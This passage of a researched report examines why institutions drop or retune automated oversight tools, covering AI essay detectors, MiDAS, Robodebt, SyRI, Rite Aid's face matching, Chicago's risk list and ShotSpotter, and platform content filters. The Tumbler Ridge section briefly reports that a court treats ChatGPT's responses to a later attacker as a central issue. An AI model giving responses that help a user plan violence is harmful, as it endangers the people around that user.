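Turning off the software did not end false accusations. Months after ACU abandoned its detector, students were still complaining online. One wrote in September 2025 that the university suspected AI had made up a heart rate in an assignment. Instructors can still suspect a paper because of its style, and Davis warned that people make mistakes too. He cited research in which even experts who regularly used AI mistook at least 4 per cent of human texts for AI writing, a higher rate than Turnitin claims for its detector. He concluded that suspicion alone was not enough for a finding against a student.

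The University of Cape Town is moving towards oral exams, observed group work and assignments in which students disclose how they used AI, according to Mashinini (2025), in *UCT scraps flawed AI detectors*. The technology analyst Arthur Goldstuck agreed that detectors were too unreliable to be conclusive but thought they could still be used for basic screening. Sukaina Walji, who directs the university's teaching centre, later told Mashabane that removing the detector had led to more honest conversations about learning. Walji did not say whether cheating had gone up or down, which is harder for the university to determine without a detector.

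The replacement is far from complete elsewhere too. England's higher education regulator and the charity Advance HE published research in November 2026 based on the views of 244 staff and 91 students. According to Goldbach's summary, it found that a significant proportion of assessments were still unsupervised, and that students could use AI to complete many of them to a high standard, sometimes in minutes.

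## How legal exposure builds up

Students flagged by AI detectors have sued their universities, and benefit claimants and civil rights groups have sued over other oversight tools. Plaintiffs rarely win on a false flag alone. Courts and regulators mostly examine how the institution handled the flag and whether it had the legal authority to use the tool.

### Newby v. Adelphi University

In August 2024, Orion Newby enrolled at Adelphi, a private university in New York State, in a support programme for students with autism and related conditions. That November a history professor gave Newby's essay a zero and reported him for using AI. Turnitin's detector had rated the essay 100 per cent AI-generated. Newby denied the charge and submitted results from two other detectors, which had both rated it human-written. In December the university's academic integrity officer found him responsible and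 ordered him to attend a plagiarism workshop. Four days later the same officer rejected his appeal.

Newby sued in July 2025. On 28 January 2026, Judge Randy Sue Marber of Nassau County Supreme Court annulled the finding and ordered Adelphi to clear Newby's record (*Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ*, 2026). New York's Supreme Court is a trial court, so other courts don't have to follow the decision.

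Marber gave four reasons. First, the day after the finding, the professor emailed Newby to say that he had expected the integrity office to make its own decision, and suggested that Newby tell the office that AI had not written the essay. In Marber's view, this at least weakened the accusation. Second, Adelphi had denied Newby an adviser of his choice, which its code of conduct promised. Third, the officer had not considered the results from the other two detectors. Fourth, an appeal to the person who made the original decision was not a meaningful appeal.

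Marber did not rule on whether Turnitin's detector was accurate or who wrote the essay. She even criticised the university for ignoring two detectors. The law firm LCW's summary, *Court Rules That University Must Expunge Record For Student* (2026), also treats the case as one about fair process. Her most debatable reason is the email, because the professor may have been explaining how to appeal. But the lack of an adviser and of an independent appeal would have been just as serious if the professor had suspected the essay without any software.

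Adelphi could therefore fix its procedures and keep the detector, which it described in court papers as "reliable, accurate and an important tool", according to Newsday. Newby's mother told the newspaper that the family had spent a six-figure sum on legal costs. The immediate penalty was only a workshop, but a second finding could have led to suspension or expulsion. Marber did not grant Newby's request for a tuition refund.

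### MiDAS and the right to a hearing

Government agencies in the US must also follow the constitutional requirement of due process, which generally means giving people notice and a chance to respond before taking their property. Michigan's unemployment agency faced years of litigation over whether its use of MiDAS violated due process.

The agency launched MiDAS in October 2013. A federal appeals court described how it worked in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (FindLaw). When MiDAS flagged a claim, it sent the claimant a questionnaire with a multiple-choice question. Certain answers led to a finding of fraud, and so did failing to reply. The claimant then had 30 days to object. After that the finding became final, and the agency could demand repayment with penalties, take part of the person's wages or intercept a tax refund. Many findings involved no human decision.

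Several residents and the Sugar Law Center, a Detroit non-profit, sued in federal court in April 2015. The agency turned off automatic fraud decisions that August. Grant Bauserman filed a class action in state court on 9 September, according to a case record in the Michigan Supreme Court's files (2021).

News reports and court documents often give MiDAS an error rate of 93 per cent. Justia's *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019), a summary of an earlier ruling, attributes the figure to the state's auditor general, but FOX 17 (2016) reported that it came from the state unemployment agency's own review of 22,427 cases. The agency later reviewed all unappealed fraud findings from October 2013 to August 2015. The results below come from the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) and, for the total, MIRS News Service's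 *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned* (2017).

| Who made the fraud finding | Cases reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| The computer alone | 40,195 | 85 per cent |
| The computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44 per cent |
| All cases | 62,784 | 70 per cent |

By the agency's count, about 85 per cent of the computer's unreviewed findings were wrong. Of the findings that an investigator had handled, 44 per cent were wrong, so adding a person to the process would not have been enough to solve the problem.

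In most of the reversed cases, the agency concluded that claimants had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud, so they could still owe money. MiDAS was therefore better at finding overpayments than its record on fraud suggests, though it penalized them as fraud. In other cases, employers had reported wages for a whole quarter, and the agency later found that the claimant had not earned them during the weeks claimed.

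*Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) describes how some claimants lost their homes or went bankrupt. MIRS News Service reports that the agency's penalty and interest fund grew from $3.1 million to $102.5 million in four years. This growth gave the agency little financial reason to question the findings.

The agency reached an agreement in the Sugar Law Center's case in early 2017. Its staff were then reviewing about 50,000 cases affecting some 40,000 residents (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2017). Carr gives 40,000 as the number of people wrongly accused, but that may be the number whose cases were under review. In August 2017 the agency said it was refunding $20.8 million.

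Bauserman's case took much longer. In 2019 the Michigan Supreme Court limited it to people from whom the state had first collected money on or after 9 March 2015, six months before he sued. This cutoff excluded most of the people whose findings the agency reversed. In July 2022 the same court ruled in *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022) that claimants could seek damages for violations of the state constitution. The parties announced a $20 million settlement three months later, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *State of Michigan Announces Settlement of Civil Rights Class Action* (2022), and a court gave final approval in January 2024. Carr estimates that the class had about 3,000 members, which works out to roughly $6,700 each before legal fees.

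The federal case against individual officials went less well for the claimants, and thousands of wrong flags did not by themselves make anyone personally liable. By 2023 only four plaintiffs remained. None had lost benefits they were still receiving, and the state had notified all four before it collected any money. The appeals court granted two supervisors immunity because no earlier ruling clearly prohibited what they had done. It did not decide whether the notices were constitutional.

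In 2015, the agency narrowed its use of MiDAS: it kept the software but no longer let a flag become a fraud finding without a person's decision. Bridge Michigan reported that, years after the fraud scandal, the state awarded Deloitte a $78 million contract to replace MiDAS.

### Robodebt and income averaging

Australia's Robodebt scheme made a mistake similar to Michigan's with quarterly wages, but did so as standard practice. Centrelink, the agency that pays benefits, compared the income people had reported each fortnight with the annual income in their tax records. From 2016 an online system asked people to explain any differences. If they didn't provide payslips or other proof, sometimes for jobs they had left years earlier, the system could spread their annual income evenly over the year and calculate a debt.

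Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first 13 fortnights of the year, then loses her job. For the other 13, she receives a benefit of A$600 a fortnight and correctly reports no income. Suppose the rules let her earn A$150 a fortnight before the benefit falls, then reduce it by 50 cents for every dollar above that.

| | Actual income | Averaged income |
|---|---|---|
| Income in each fortnight on benefits | A$0 | A$1,000 |
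| Correct benefit | A$600 | A$175 |
| Apparent overpayment per fortnight | A$0 | A$425 |
| Debt over 13 fortnights | A$0 | A$5,525 |

The tax record and her reports are both correct, but averaging produces a debt of A$5,525. Someone with a steady income all year would not have this problem, but people on benefits are unusually likely to have irregular earnings because many move in and out of work.

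Averaging was unlawful as well as inaccurate. The law based each payment on what a person earned in that fortnight, so an average could not prove a debt. According to the 2023 royal commission report on the scheme, government lawyers had warned about this in 2014. From 2017, some members of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals also rejected debts based on averaging. The department did not appeal those decisions and the tribunal did not publish them, so each one helped the person who had complained but did not stop the scheme.

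Madeleine Masterton, a nurse, challenged her debt in the Federal Court in February 2019. The government then reduced it to zero, which removed the main reason for a ruling. Deanna Amato brought a second case that June. While the cases were pending, the Solicitor-General advised the government that the method was unlawful. On 19 November 2019 the government announced that it would stop raising debts from averaging alone. Eight days later, with the government's consent, the court declared Amato's debt invalid.

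The repayments were far larger than Michigan's. In 2020 the government promised to refund about A$721 million, and later that year it agreed to pay A$112 million in compensation to settle a class action. Justice Bernard Murphy approved that settlement in 2021 and called Robodebt a massive failure of public administration. The royal commission then uncovered more evidence of what officials had known, and lawyers for the claimants sought to reopen the settlement. In September 2025, almost six years after the scheme ended, the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation, subject to court approval.

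### SyRI and the secret risk model

The Dutch government's System Risk Indication, or SyRI, combined records on matters such as work, taxes, benefits, debts and housing to identify people at higher risk of committing fraud. A flag could lead to an investigation but did not itself stop a payment. Local authorities and national agencies used the system in selected, mostly poorer neighbourhoods.

Several civil rights groups and two individuals sued the state in 2018, and a trade union joined them. They challenged the law that authorised SyRI, so they did not need to find someone whom the system had wrongly flagged. They argued that the law violated the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights.

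On 5 February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled for the claimants. The judges accepted that the state could use new technology against fraud. But the government had kept the risk model and its indicators secret, partly because it feared people would adapt their behaviour to avoid detection, so neither the court nor the people flagged could check how the model reached its results. The state also did not automatically tell people when it had created a risk report on them. The court saw a danger of unintended discrimination against people from poorer or immigrant backgrounds. It concluded that the law did not strike a fair balance and declared it non-binding.

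The court ruled without knowing how many flags were wrong. A more accurate model would have faced the same objection if the government had kept it secret. Publishing an accurate error rate would not have been enough, because the judgment also concerned how much personal data the state could combine and with what safeguards.

SyRI had practical problems before the judgment. Rotterdam's mayor stopped the city's project in July 2019 after a disagreement with the ministry over the data used, and the newspaper *de Volkskrant* had reported that SyRI had uncovered no new fraud. The judgment still mattered because it prevented the government from starting new projects under the same law. The government decided not to appeal.

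### Rite Aid's face matching

A company that uses an oversight tool on its customers may break consumer protection law. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a practice as unfair if it causes substantial harm that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. The FTC can therefore weigh the harm from a tool's false flags against the tool's usefulness.

Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain, used facial recognition in hundreds of shops between 2012 and 2020. It built a database of people it suspected of shoplifting or other misconduct, and the software alerted staff when a customer's face appeared to match. Employees might then follow the customer, order them to leave or call the police. In its complaint of December 2023, the FTC alleged that the system had produced thousands of false matches, one of which led staff to search an 11-year-old girl. It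 also alleged that the software had matched a single image to customers more than 900 times over five days, in over 130 shops across the country.

The complaint focused on Rite Aid's lack of precautions. According to the FTC, the company had not tested the system's accuracy before using it, had added poor-quality photographs to the database and had not tracked how often alerts were wrong. False matches were also more common in areas with large Black or Asian populations. Rite Aid disputed the allegations but accepted an order that banned it from using facial recognition for security for five years. It also had to delete the images it had collected and any algorithms built from them, but it paid no fine.

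Rite Aid had switched the system off in 2020, around the time Reuters published an investigation into it and, according to the company, before the FTC began its own inquiry. Because the system was already off, the FTC's order could only prevent Rite Aid from bringing it back and warn other retailers.

### Who can sue

People a tool wrongly flags usually have a clearer legal claim than people harmed by a case it misses. Newby had a disciplinary record, and Amato had a letter demanding money. Each could identify the institution responsible, show the loss and ask a court to reverse the decision.

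Missed fraud against a benefits agency mainly costs taxpayers, and no single taxpayer loses enough to sue. If a detector misses an AI-written essay, honest classmates may get slightly worse marks by comparison, but they will probably never know. Even someone who suffers serious harm, such as the pupil stabbed with a knife that a scanner had missed, must usually show that the institution owed them protection and that a competent check would have prevented the harm. US law generally does not require people or companies to protect strangers from someone else's crimes, though there are exceptions.

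This imbalance gives an institution's lawyers a reason to favour a higher threshold, or no tool at all. But suing over a false flag is hard too. Newby's family could afford a six-figure legal bill. Most of the people MiDAS wrongly accused were outside the class that shared the settlement, and many Rite Aid customers would not have known why staff were following them. An agency could therefore produce tens of thousands of false flags before facing a serious legal threat.

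The imbalance is also weaker when the tool worked. If it flagged someone who later hurt others, the victims can point to the warning the institution received and the people who reviewed it.

### OpenAI and the Tumbler Ridge attack

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated monitoring flagged a ChatGPT account belonging to Jesse Van Rootselaar, who lived in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, Canada. According to Michigan Public (2026), it flagged the account for "gun violence activity and planning". In a letter to a Canadian minister, O'Leary (2026), an OpenAI vice president, confirmed that human reviewers examined the account and that the company banned it but did not tell the police, because it saw no credible and imminent planning, its threshold for a referral.

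On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar, then 18, killed eight people at her home and the local secondary school before killing herself. OpenAI discovered that she had opened a second account only after the police released her name. O'Leary wrote that the company had since made its criteria more flexible and would report the first account to the police if it found it today. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later apologised to the town for not alerting the police.

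Seven lawsuits followed in April, accusing OpenAI of negligence and of supplying a defective product. Thirty more plaintiffs brought the total to 37 claims, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*. The government of British Columbia also sued, alleging that OpenAI's leaders rejected an internal recommendation to notify the police, according to Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*.

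In September, OpenAI argued that courts in British Columbia should hear the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits because they concern the province's police, schools and health services (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). In December it argued that it had no duty to warn. US courts have sometimes required psychotherapists to act when a patient seriously threatens an identifiable person, and OpenAI said it did not have that kind of relationship with its users, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), a blog post based on TechCrunch's reporting.

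No court has yet decided whether OpenAI had to act on the flag, and these cases may not produce a clear answer, because they also concern what ChatGPT told Van Rootselaar. CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley, in a 3 December order making most of the court papers public, called the chatbot's responses a central issue. The plaintiffs could win because of those responses without establishing a general duty to report flagged users.

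The case has nevertheless pushed OpenAI to strengthen its automated oversight, unlike the universities that dropped their detectors. O'Leary promised to reassess the automated system's thresholds and improve detection of people who return after a ban. OpenAI's policy still requires an "imminent and credible risk" before the company contacts the police (*Our commitment to community safety*, 2026), but users no longer have to have stated a target, method and time.

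More reports to the police would also mean more reports about innocent people, because so few users plan attacks. Suppose 100 out of 100 million users are planning an attack. If OpenAI reported all of them but also one in every 100,000 of the others, the police would receive about 1,000 reports about people who were writing fiction, venting anger or asking about the news. A company could therefore reduce its legal risk from failing to report attackers but increase its risk from reporting innocent people.

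A duty to act on flags, with liability for ignoring them, might also discourage companies from monitoring their users, unless the law requires monitoring too. A company that did not monitor would have no record of a warning that it failed to pass on.

### Lawsuits before judgments

In none of the five decided cases did a final ruling switch off a tool that was still running.

| Case | First legal action | Change to the tool | Main ruling or settlement |
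|---|---|---|---|
| MiDAS | April 2015 | Automatic fraud decisions ended in August 2015 | October 2022 |
| Robodebt | February 2019 | Debts based on averaging alone ended in November 2019 | November 2019, eight days later |
| SyRI | 2018 | Rotterdam's project ended in July 2019 | February 2020 |
| Rite Aid | After the shutdown, according to the company | Switched off in 2020 | December 2023 |
| Adelphi | July 2025 | None ordered | January 2026 |

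The judgments and settlements mostly confirmed decisions that institutions had already made, but a lawsuit can influence an institution long before a judge rules. The clearest example is Australia, where the government gave up averaging after its own lawyer advised, during the litigation, that the method was unlawful. In Michigan, the agency ended automatic decisions four months after the first federal case began, although the timing alone does not show that the case caused the change. The evidence of such influence is weaker for SyRI, since Rotterdam stopped after a dispute about data, and there is none for Rite Aid if the company's account of the timing is right.

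Five well-known cases cannot show how often this happens. Court rulings forced officials to give up some of the care-eligibility algorithms that Johnson and colleagues studied, and most of the legal challenges that Redden and colleagues listed succeeded. An institution may also drop a tool because its lawyers expect a claim, and outsiders would probably never learn why.

On this evidence, pending cases contribute to abandonment more often than final judgments do. A judgment mainly determines who receives compensation and whether the institution may use the tool again. If the fault lies in how people handled a flag, as at Adelphi, even losing in court gives the institution no legal reason to abandon the tool.

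## Public trust, politics and the end of two police tools in Chicago

The Chicago police stopped using two oversight tools between 2019 and 2024: the Strategic Subject List, which scored people's risk of being in a shooting, and the gunshot detection network ShotSpotter. Each tool ended when its funding or contract ran out, not because of a court order. An election promise also helped end ShotSpotter.

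Accounts of why institutions abandon oversight tools often mention a loss of trust, which may have occurred in any of three groups. Staff who stop trusting a tool tend to ignore its flags. People flagged by the tool may lose trust in the institution behind it and then complain, sue or stop cooperating. The wider public mostly learns about a tool from the news, but it can vote out the officials responsible.

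One group may trust a tool that another fears. Some Chicago officers used gunshot alerts to justify searching people. The community advocates Patel interviewed for *The Costs of Technology* worried most about heavy policing of mostly Black and Latino neighbourhoods and about prosecutors using alerts as evidence. The interviews don't show how many residents shared these concerns.

### Trust after the Dutch childcare benefits affair

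It is harder to show that a failed tool lowers trust in the institution itself. The Dutch childcare benefits scandal is a possible test. The tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, with the help of a risk-scoring model, and demanded repayments that many could not afford. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

Trust in Dutch politics fell sharply around that time. *A longitudinal study of decreased trust during the corona pandemic* found that 69 per cent of the population trusted the government when the pandemic began, but only 29 per cent did a year and a half later. Statistics Netherlands' *Trust in Parliament at 10-year low* reports that 25 per cent had confidence in the lower house at the end of 2022. The agency's *Trust in politicians and parliament in 2025 at lowest level since 2012* gives the same figure for 2025 and puts trust in politicians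 at 21 per cent.

These surveys cannot show how much of the fall the affair caused. There were also lockdowns in the same year and a half, and trust had peaked in 2020, so part of the drop may have been a return to normal. Almost 80 per cent of the Dutch still had confidence in the judiciary, the police and health care in late 2022. In 2025, 47 per cent trusted civil servants, more than twice the share that trusted politicians. People may have blamed ministers more than the officials who ran the system, but "civil servants" covers far more than the tax authority. A better test would compare changes in trust among wrongly accused parents with changes among similar parents whom the authority had left alone.

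### The Strategic Subject List

The first version of the Strategic Subject List was meant to identify people at risk of being killed. It used records of co-arrests, in which the police arrest two or more people together. For each person, the model counted the homicide victims among that person's co-arrestees and among the people arrested with those co-arrestees. Recent links to victims counted for more, and each additional link raised the estimated risk by more than the one before.

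*Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) evaluated this version for the RAND Corporation, a research organisation. In March 2013, police headquarters sent district commanders a list of 426 people. The list was meant to include the 20 people with the highest scores in each district, plus anyone whose estimated risk was at least 500 times that of the general public, but staff changed some of the names by hand.

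Headquarters gave the commanders little guidance on what to do with the list. The researchers observed 48 presentations at the department's crime-review meetings, and more than two-thirds did not mention the list. In most districts, officers simply tried to make more contact with the people on it.

The researchers first tested whether the list had reduced homicides citywide. After the list was introduced, Chicago had about four fewer homicides a month than expected from the earlier trend. But when the researchers repeated the analysis with a false start date in each of the six previous months, they found a larger drop every time. Homicides had therefore begun to fall before the list existed.

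They also compared the listed people with former arrestees who were not on the list, weighting the comparison group to match on scores, ages and arrest records. Over the following year, being on the list made no detectable difference to a person's chance of being shot or killed, but it made them 2.88 times as likely to be arrested for a shooting.

That last result depends on nine arrests among the listed people and five in the matched group. It was also the only significant result among five outcomes, so it may be due to chance. If the effect was real, it may be because, as the police said, they looked at people on this list of likely victims as possible suspects after a shooting.

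Only three of the 405 people killed in Chicago that year were on the list. Those three were 0.7 per cent of the people listed, while 0.003 per cent of residents without a criminal record were killed. The people listed by the model were at far higher risk than most, but more than 99 per cent of them were not killed.

Because commanders did so little with the list, the evaluation cannot show whether the idea was bad or the police carried it out badly. The evaluation was also out of date when it was published, since the police said they were already using version 5. The developers reported that 29 per cent of the top 400 people on a later list were involved in gun violence within 18 months. According to the Chicago Office of Inspector General, neither the police nor RAND evaluated versions 2 to 5.

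The inspector general's review in January 2020 found that some officers misunderstood the scores. One district commander estimated that 95 per cent of people with a score were gang members or associates, and an intelligence officer said that all of them were. In police data, 16 per cent were confirmed gang members. The model also counted arrests that had not led to a conviction. A high score could lead to an official warning visit, after which a person might face harsher charges if the police arrested them again.

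When the review appeared, the ACLU of Illinois, a civil liberties group, pointed to years of public criticism and a study that had found the models ineffective. The timing of the shutdown suggests that the loss of funding was the more immediate cause. The police had received $3.8 million in federal grants to develop the models. The grant period ended on 30 September 2019, and they closed the programme a month later, more than three years after the RAND evaluation. In January 2019 they still had no plan for running the model without the grant, and by August they had not obtained a copy from the university that built it. Criticism may still explain why nobody tried harder to keep the model.

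### How ShotSpotter locates a gunshot

When ShotSpotter's sensors pick up a bang, software compares when the sound reached each one. Sound travels about 340 metres a second, so if the bang reaches one sensor a second before another, its source is about 340 metres closer to the first. The source must therefore lie on a particular curve, and the times from other sensors narrow its location to a small area. The system also uses the direction the sound came from.

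A reviewer at the company then listens to the recording and decides whether the sound was gunfire or something similar, such as fireworks. If the reviewer confirms gunfire, police analysts pass the alert to the city's emergency office, which sends officers with the same priority as it would for a life-threatening 911 call.

Chicago installed an early gunshot detection system with its street cameras in 2003 but later abandoned it, judging it ineffective and too expensive. In August 2018 Chicago signed a three-year, $33 million contract for ShotSpotter, which already covered 12 of the city's 22 police districts.

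### Alerts without evidence

The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021) examined every alert that led the city to send officers between January 2020 and May 2021.

| | Alerts | Share of all alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Officers sent | 50,176 | 100 per cent |
| Outcome recorded | 41,830 | 83.4 per cent |
| Evidence of a gun crime | 4,556 | 9.1 per cent |
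| Linked to a documented stop of a person | 1,056 | 2.1 per cent |
| Gun found in a linked stop | 152 | 0.3 per cent |

Officers found evidence of a gun crime in 10.9 per cent of the alerts with a recorded outcome. Even if every alert without one had involved a gun crime, the share of all alerts would have been only 26 per cent.

The company replied that its system was 97 per cent accurate, as Campus Safety's *Accuracy of ShotSpotter Gunshot Detection in Question* (2021) reported. Both figures could be correct, because ShotSpotter is supposed to detect gunfire, whereas the inspector general counted evidence of gun crime. An officer who finds an empty street cannot tell whether nobody fired a gun or someone fired one and left, which also makes the company's figure hard to check. The Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, concluded from the wider research that few alerts are demonstrably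 wrong but many are unproductive.

The inspector general also found that alerts could affect people who were nowhere near the sound that triggered them. The office reviewed a sample of 72 stop reports that mentioned ShotSpotter but were not filed under an alert's number. In ten of them, officers cited the general frequency of alerts in the area as a reason for the stop or for how they conducted it. Only one of those ten stops led to an arrest. An alert that produced no evidence could therefore help justify a search weeks later, because it added to the area's total.

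Opposition to ShotSpotter grew in March 2021, when an officer responding to an alert killed 13-year-old Adam Toledo, according to *Evidence of What, for Whom?* (2024).

### The contract and the mayor

The original contract was due to end on 19 August 2021, but in December 2020 the city extended it by two years. The inspector general's report appeared on 24 August 2021, too late to affect that decision. It concluded that the available data did not clearly demonstrate the tool's value, and called for better data before any further extension.

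Brandon Johnson became mayor in 2023 after promising to end the contract, according to The Washington Times (2024). When the contract came up for renewal again in early 2024, he hastily negotiated a nine-month extension at a significantly higher rate than the city had paid over the previous year, WBEZ (2024) reported.

Some council members wanted to keep the system. An order before the council in May 2024 would have made the police report how often alerts led to arrests, shell casings and weapons, and how often the sensors detected shots that nobody had reported to 911. The order covered gaps similar to those the inspector general had found almost three years earlier. SoundThinking, the company behind ShotSpotter, called the planned removal a "tragic mistake", according to Undark's *In Some Cities, Second Thoughts About Gunshot Detection Sensors* (2024). The service still ended on 22 September.

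When a tool's contract is about to expire, its supporters have to persuade someone to renew it, whereas before then its opponents would have to persuade someone to break it, which may be expensive. Johnson could therefore end the service by declining to renew its contract, even though council members objected. The Strategic Subject List also ended when its grant ran out, and Washington State University dropped its AI detector when the subscription came up for renewal.

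A contract's expiry date also gives campaigners a deadline and lets a candidate make a promise that is easy to keep. The date is unrelated to how well the tool works, so a city may drop a useful tool or extend a poor one because of when the contract ends. Chicago at least had more evidence by 2024. Undark reports that nobody had published an independent study of the city's system when it began expanding in 2017. Vital City's *Learning about ShotSpotter — and Gun Violence — from Chicago* argued that there was enough valid research to inform the decision by the time the city cancelled.

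### Response times with and without the sensors

The sensors may have been delaying some police responses, although critics of their removal expected responses to become slower without them. Topper and Ferrazares (2024), in *The Unintended Consequences of Policing Technology*, studied 911 calls from 2016 to 2022. The 12 districts with ShotSpotter received it at different times between January 2017 and May 2018, so the researchers could compare changes in response times in districts that had just received the sensors with changes in districts that had not.

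After Chicago introduced ShotSpotter, the police took about a minute (23 per cent) longer to send an officer to the most urgent calls. The time from call to arrival rose by about two minutes (13 per cent), and the chance of an arrest fell by 9 per cent. The delays were longer when fewer officers were on duty or alerts were more frequent. The city was sending officers to about 70 alerts a day, which took roughly 75 hours of their time.

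Arrival times were missing for about 45 per cent of calls, so the evidence on dispatch times is stronger. The police also opened new analysis centres in many of these districts around the same time, which makes the sensors' effect harder to isolate.

The shutdown let researchers look for the opposite change. In May 2026, the UChicago Justice Project's *Chicago After Shotspotter* compared response times in police beats, the small areas that officers patrol. It covered the most urgent calls, except those about gunshots.

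| Improvement in average response time | Beats that had sensors | Other beats | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six months before the shutdown and six months after | 4.22 minutes | 2.04 minutes | 2.18 minutes |
| January to September 2024 and the same months in 2025 | 2.36 minutes | 1.10 minutes | 1.26 minutes |

Johnson cited the 4.2 minutes as support for his decision, but beats that had never had sensors improved too. SoundThinking's *Evaluating Gunshot Detection Technology Impact Requires the Right Measures* objected that the main comparison was between a summer and a winter. The company is an interested party, but it is right about the seasons. The project's monthly figures show that beats with sensors were slower than the others from April to June 2024, about the same from July to September, and clearly faster only from December.

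SoundThinking claimed that a year-on-year comparison would show almost no effect. The Justice Project's own year-on-year comparison shows a difference of 1.26 minutes. This is probably the best available estimate of the change after removal, although it has no margin of error and the beats with sensors had much more gun violence than those without. City Journal's *A Weak Justification for Dropping ShotSpotter* adds that the city does not record response times reliably. Even so, the result points in the same direction as what Topper and Ferrazares found when the sensors were installed.

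Neither study measured how quickly officers reached gunfire, which is what ShotSpotter is meant to improve. According to Chicago police data from 2019 to 2024 cited by SoundThinking, officers responded about 2.4 minutes faster to gun violence reported only by ShotSpotter than to gun violence reported only through 911. In Kansas City, researchers found that alerts came an average of 93 seconds before the first 911 call about the same incident. In a summary, the National Institute of Justice, the US Justice Department's research agency, also reported that responses to gunfire were faster, but that alerts led to no more police enforcement than 911 calls did. ShotSpotter probably brought officers to gunfire sooner while making people with other emergencies wait longer.

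### Deaths among gunshot victims

A faster response to gunfire could justify some delay elsewhere if it saved lives. *Researchers* (2024), an opinion article in the *Chicago Tribune* by the University of Chicago Crime Lab, presented evidence that it did. The Crime Lab is separate from the university's Justice Project.

According to SoundThinking's summary of the analysis, the researchers compared shootings on either side of the boundaries between districts with and without sensors. After ShotSpotter arrived, the share of gunshot victims who died was about 4 percentage points lower on the side with sensors. The overall rate was 17 per cent. Applied to the 2,124 shootings in those areas in 2023, that difference amounts to about 85 lives saved a year.

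This is the strongest evidence in ShotSpotter's favour, but it is uncertain. The researchers put the chance that the technology saved lives on this scale at roughly three in four, well below the level researchers usually require. The share of victims who died could also have fallen without any lives being saved, if alerts led the police to people with minor wounds whom they would otherwise never have counted. The Crime Lab was not entirely independent, because it had helped the police set up the centres that handled the alerts.

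Other studies did not find a similar benefit. A 2024 analysis by researchers at several universities, cited by Undark, found that the system had "no effect" on fatal shootings. Topper and Ferrazares found no significant change in the number of gun victims or gun-related arrests across the city. The Manhattan Institute's review does credit ShotSpotter with helping the police find shell casings and abandoned guns that they would otherwise have missed, which might help solve crimes later.

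Johnson's critics pointed to several gunshot victims who died in the weeks after the shutdown, according to The Washington Times, but these deaths do not show that an alert would have saved anyone. The Justice Project reports that homicides in the former ShotSpotter beats fell by 32.1 per cent between the first nine months of 2024 and the same period in 2025. This does not show that removing the sensors was harmless, because the city was also expanding its violence prevention programmes and fewer people may have been shot in the first place. The most useful figure would be the share of gunshot victims who died, which should have risen in the former ShotSpotter areas after September 2024 if the Crime Lab was right.

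### Effects that outlast the tool

Ehsan and colleagues (2022) use the term "algorithmic imprint" for the effects that remain after an institution removes an algorithm. Johnson and colleagues explain that an algorithm can change an institution's infrastructure and working practices, as well as wider social norms, and that these changes can persist without the software.

The warning visits in Chicago may be an example. The police continued them after scrapping the risk scores, but chose people in other ways. Someone who receives a visit may still face harsher charges after a later arrest.

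ShotSpotter may also have changed what residents do when they hear gunfire. The inspector general's 2021 report cites a study in St. Louis, where 911 calls about shots fell by about 30 per cent after the city installed the sensors. If people in Chicago also stopped calling because they assumed the sensors would detect the shots, some gunfire may have gone unreported after the shutdown. A before-and-after study could then make removing the system look more harmful than never installing it.

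Chicago may install gunshot detection again. In May 2026 Johnson argued that the police were doing better without it, while his administration was considering bids from other companies, according to the Miami Herald (2026). A week later, Axios' *Chicago pols clash over shot detection report* (2026) described growing frustration that the city had not replaced ShotSpotter after two years. If Chicago accepts one of the bids, it will have given up gunshot detection and then returned to it twice.

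## Content filters are usually narrowed instead of removed

When a content filter blocks too many harmless posts or requests, large online platforms and AI companies usually change its settings and leave it running. Chicago could end ShotSpotter by letting a contract run out, but these companies run their own filters, so no renewal date forces them to decide whether to keep one. YouTube, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI have all adjusted filters since 2020, though some of the changes increased false flags.

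### What an operator can change

Suppose a platform runs a filter for bullying. It can change at least five settings.

| Setting | One option | Another option |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Flag posts that score above 0.6 | Flag only posts that score above 0.95 |
| Scope | Scan every post | Check only posts that users report |
| What a flag triggers | Remove the post and penalise the account | Hold the post until a person has read it |
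| Who is exempt | Nobody | Verified news organisations |
| Whether the user is told | Hide the post without notice | Tell the user which rule the post broke |

Raising the threshold reduces false flags but lets more bullying through. Softening the response to a flag makes each mistake less harmful but doesn't change how many there are. Exempting a group that the filter often flags wrongly prevents those mistakes, but the filter will then miss any real bullies in it. Telling users doesn't change who gets flagged, but it lets them object to mistakes. It also helps rule-breakers work out what the filter misses.

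A university that drops its AI detector can still mark essays because instructors read them anyway, but nobody could watch everything that people upload to YouTube. YouTube says it uses automated systems because hundreds of hours of new video arrive every minute. At 300 hours a minute, 18,000 people would have to be watching at any given moment to see each video once.

Changing a setting is also quick and easy to reverse, and a company can often do it without telling anyone. Outsiders mostly hear about the changes companies announce, so the known cases may understate how often companies switch a filter off altogether.

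### YouTube without its reviewers

When YouTube's software flags a video, a human reviewer normally decides whether it breaks the rules. Reviewers clear millions of these videos each quarter, according to YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020).

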